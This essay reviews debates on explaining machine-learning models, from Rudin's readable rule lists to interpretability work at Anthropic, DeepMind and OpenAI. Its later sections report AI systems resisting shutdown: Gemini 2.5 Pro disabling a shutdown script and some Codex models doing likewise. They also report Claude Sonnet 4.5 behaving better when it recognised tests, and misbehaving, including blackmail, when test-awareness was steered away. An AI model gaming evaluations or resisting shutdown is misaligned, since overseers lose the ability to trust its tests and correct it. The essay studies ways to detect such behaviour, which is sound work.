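With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule corrects more than 1% of the cases. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

Matching the accuracy of COMPAS, a secret questionnaire, is weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that people could probably read it if its owner published it. The three rules could replace COMPAS but wouldn't explain its scores, because two models with the same error rates can disagree about many individuals.

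Rudin's other examples are better. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked for a black box and an explanation of it. A readable additive model predicted defaults as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

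Rudin suggests that accurate readable models may be common because a limited amount of data usually fits many different models almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one. This is plausible, but two equally accurate readable models in the set could disagree about a loan applicant, with one accepting her and the other refusing her. The second would truthfully show why it refused her, but not that refusing her was right. Readable models can also mislead people about the world, as the bank's two-term model did when it gave weight to the date.

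All this evidence comes from tables of meaningful features, such as age and debts. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. One of them classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat look like those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training photographs. These networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. But they learn what counts as similar, so a person can see which throats the network matched without knowing why it matched them.

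Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker requirement would make companies report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She thinks the main obstacle is that nobody can charge much for a model made of three rules. The reporting requirement seems hard to object to for loans and bail, where readable models have done well and opaque ones have no clear advantage. It would do little for chatbots, because nobody has a readable model that can do the same work.

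### Short explanations that predict

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends the simplified explanations that Rudin attacks. Zerilli argues that a brief explanation of a model is often good enough for judging a decision if it accurately predicts what the model will do in other cases. Similarly, if a town council bans tall buildings, it is more useful for residents to hear that the council wanted to protect the area's parks than to see scans of the councillors' brains during the vote.

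He borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The easiest way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, and then to look for good moves. This works whether or not the computer wants anything. Similarly, "it thinks snow means wolf" summarises the classifier that mistook huskies for wolves. The summary predicts the classifier's mistakes and is enough for anyone to reject the classifier's reasoning.

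Rudin and Zerilli disagree about how to explain a model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Rudin considers an explanation that cites race unfaithful. Zerilli admits that it is somewhat misleading but considers it valuable if it predicts the scores, because it reveals a real correlation. Testing the explanation by Zerilli's own standard, how well it predicts the scores, can settle part of the disagreement. The explanation might predict most scores well and still fail for Black defendants with no record and white defendants with long ones. The test has to include enough of these defendants because their scores distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses criminal history.

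Zerilli agrees that people sometimes need more detail, for instance to repair a malfunction. He also discusses correlations that nobody can make sense of. A doctor may learn from a brief explanation that asthma lowers the risk score, but a doctor who doesn't know why can't tell whether to act on it.

He assumes that machine-learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for the systems he had in mind, such as a network that sorts prisoners by risk, but it is no longer safe to assume this of all models. Some language models now behave differently when they recognise a test, so predictions of their behaviour based on test results can be badly wrong.

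### Can explanation keep up?

People can take in only so much information at once, so Sarkar (2022) infers in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanations must leave out more as models grow. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. Studying the training data doesn't solve the problem either, since Sarkar estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need almost four years to read what the 2020 language model GPT-3 learned from.

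He concludes that models are probably growing more complex as we get better at explaining them, and that we may never catch up, but that this matters less than it seems. Nobody can fully explain a human brain, yet "my bus was cancelled" is a good explanation for being late. Models can also be useful before anyone explains them, or even when they are wrong. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the planets' positions with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. People also rarely want an explanation for everyday tools such as film recommendations.

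The answer to a particular question can be short however large the model is, as the bus example shows, so the point about size is weaker than it looks. A billion-to-one ratio would matter if someone wanted to reconstruct the whole model from one paragraph. Checking the answer does get harder as models grow, because a larger model has more parts that could make it false.

The astronomers are also a special case, since they could compare every prediction with the sky. Sarkar's other example is a spelling corrector that mishandles technical terms, which the user can correct herself. Both models were useful despite being wrong because people could see their mistakes. A lender can't check its refusals that way. Sarkar accepts that explanations are important when errors are serious, and he expects companies to use the same large models for trivial and risky work.

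### An MRI for AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also describes a race between explanation and complexity, but he thinks losing it would be dangerous. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he called it basically unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how very powerful AI works. He argued that a model might learn to deceive people or seek power, and that asking it whether it had would be like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He also hopes that looking inside models will help developers block attempts to extract dangerous information and let banks use AI where the law requires an explanation.

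Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie. He bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set itself the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei also argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability.

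His evidence included over 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, perhaps 3% of the total, since he estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. He also cited circuits, such as one in which a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activated "Texas" and then "Austin". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports another example, in which Claude had to continue a poem after a line ending in "grab it". Claude had activated "rabbit" before it began the next line, which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end.

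The most relevant evidence that interpretability could diagnose faults in a model, as an MRI does in a patient, comes from an audit. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, and other teams tried to find out what it was. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out that some solutions amounted to a clever text search, because the auditors' data included the suspicious documents used to plant the fault. A fault that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

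### The case against looking for mechanisms

A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think large networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that researchers should study them from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. They also argue that a short explanation of a network would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones, and that nobody would have needed such a big network if a few simple rules could capture what it does.

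They also list a decade of disappointments, including guided backpropagation. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, the small networks that search for features, were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

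This record is a good reason to doubt new claims. The argument from complexity is less convincing, because it counts more against a complete explanation of a network than against an answer to one question about it. The objection about unusual cases also applies to the top-down approach, since a summary of a model's general tendencies can miss those cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. They point out that an MRI scan shows blood flow, not the work of each neuron, so Amodei's MRI comparison suits their approach better than his. They are right about the comparison, and Amodei's goal of a reliable check-up does not require a complete list of circuits.

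### Judging methods by tasks

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its paper, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends that researchers pick a problem that matters for safety and a measurable task that stands in for it, called a proxy task. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first and using complicated ones only if those fail.

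The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour (acting against its developers' intentions) had fallen to 0% in the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%.

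The best such direction, called a steering vector, came from comparing the activations for just two prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately, and now thinks it would have learned more from practical tasks. The team had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still finds the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

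Other researchers dispute some of these comparisons. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper whose title says even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering, and a reply whose title says the autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Both could be right, since the result may depend on how people choose the features and measure success.

DeepMind's other main example needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would shut down when it requested the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its chain of thought and concluded that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. When the prompt said that shutting down took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

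### The reply from ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold for a while, but nobody knows when it will fail. Someone who understands the program is more likely to know which changes would break it. Gao expects future AI to look very different from current models, so he considers this understanding especially valuable.

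He also argues that researchers are making measurable progress. The circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences about Anna and Tom has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They trained new language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then removed every part that a task didn't need.

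This is a real improvement, but Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, because his group built models that were easier to understand instead of explaining an existing one. That makes the work closer to Rudin's programme than to the search for circuits in GPT-2. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that training bigger and sparser models gave greater capability with simpler circuits. This supports Rudin's view that models can often be both capable and easy to understand, though only for small models and simple tasks so far. DeepMind's team sees no sign that readable models will become cheap enough to compete with the leading ones, and Gao agrees that his method can't reach that scale by itself. He hopes for a fully readable version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model, because researchers might learn from it how to build the next one.

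Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests his group can think of. In one such test, researchers would replace a model's activations with the values the explanations predict and check whether the model still works as well. A commenter on his essay says full understanding is unattainable because models contain too much detail about the world for any person to hold in mind. Even a single explanation is hard to confirm, because if researchers disable a component and nothing changes, another component may have taken over its function.

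Less than a year later, work by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire suggested that networks might be easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses this work. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the theory that networks pack many unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function.

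An OpenAI employee called this perhaps one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, but many interpretability researchers, including Gao, were much less excited. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but warns against treating it as a jump from 1.7% of neurons to 90%, because the figures aren't comparable. An obvious check would be to repeat the audit on a copy of the model with random weights, since Heap and colleagues found that even random networks can seem to contain features with clear meanings. If the 90% figure holds up, it would weaken Hendrycks and Hiscott's case that networks have no neat parts. Researchers would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce a decision.

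### Facts and purposes

Some of these proposals serve different purposes. Rudin's three rules would help a defendant challenge a bail decision more than a map of a chatbot's neurons would, but they wouldn't help Anthropic find out whether Claude is deceptive. Zerilli limits his argument to judging decisions, and Sarkar is mostly concerned with everyday use.

Amodei, Hendrycks, Nanda and Gao all want to prevent disasters from powerful AI, so they disagree mainly about facts and forecasts. Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models, and it gives extra weight to work that will be useful within two to five years. If Gao is right that those systems will look very different, much of what people learn from today's models may not apply to them. Amodei's timetable makes the choice harder, because the powerful AI he expected could arrive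 before the scan of models' internals he wanted.

They also disagree about how discoveries happen. A commenter on DeepMind's essay observes that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. At a workshop, Bau answered Nanda with a story about Venetian glassmaking (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). Nanda's team accepts that curiosity can lead to breakthroughs and wants some researchers to follow it, but thinks too many already do. The team admits that it can't easily tell whether reverse engineering is overcrowded. It advises researchers to explore for about two weeks and then look for a task that would confirm any discovery.

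One disagreement in the comments is about what the research should achieve. The commenter who brought up Newton wants research that, if it works, lets people know in advance that a system will be safe. Another replies that practical methods could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure beforehand. A method that usually works is enough for someone who wants to reduce the risk, but someone who wants assurance before releasing a powerful model also needs to know when the method will fail.

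### Can success on a task replace ground truth?

Success on a task can support the claim that a method works on that task. A claim about the mechanism needs a task that wrong explanations would usually fail. Suppose researchers think an explanation has a 20% chance of being right, and that a right explanation would pass a test 95% of the time. If wrong explanations pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 28%. If they pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 83%.

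Ordinary performance is usually the easier kind of test. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) warns that if researchers judge everything by a task, they will keep the methods that beat the baseline, whether or not those methods explain the model. DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". This detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every lie that a careful model tells.

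But a task can also test understanding directly. Banyan Hill's *Researchers Just Unlocked AI's Black Box* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from eight to six. If Claude had associated webs directly with the number eight, the swap should have made no difference. The result is good evidence that Claude used "spider" as an intermediate step, though not that the researchers had found every step.

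The shutdown experiment is less conclusive. Clearer instructions stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, as they should have if it was confused about which instruction took priority. But the same instructions might also have stopped a model that preferred to keep running and would obey a direct order. The organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may explain Gemini's behaviour but not theirs.

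In the Sonnet case, the missing ground truth is how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. The 8% figure might reflect that behaviour, or the steering vector might have included something related to misbehaviour and caused the problem itself. Google DeepMind considers the second explanation unlikely but says that researchers need to check for it. Anthropic's team had also found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail. Counting mentions of tests can't show whether those vectors changed what the model wrote and not what it believed, or whether the vector that did lead to blackmail added something new.

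Researchers could get closer to an answer by testing the steering vector on models whose behaviour they already know. They could train two models to recognise tests, one that misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it and one that never misbehaves. A sound steering vector should reveal the first model's misbehaviour without making the second misbehave. If the second misbehaved too, the vector would be causing that misbehaviour. Nanda's team already recommends models with planted behaviour for narrow questions like this, but warns that such models can have quirks that real models lack. A vector that passed would deserve more trust on Sonnet, but researchers could still only estimate Sonnet's true rate of misbehaviour, because nobody planted it.
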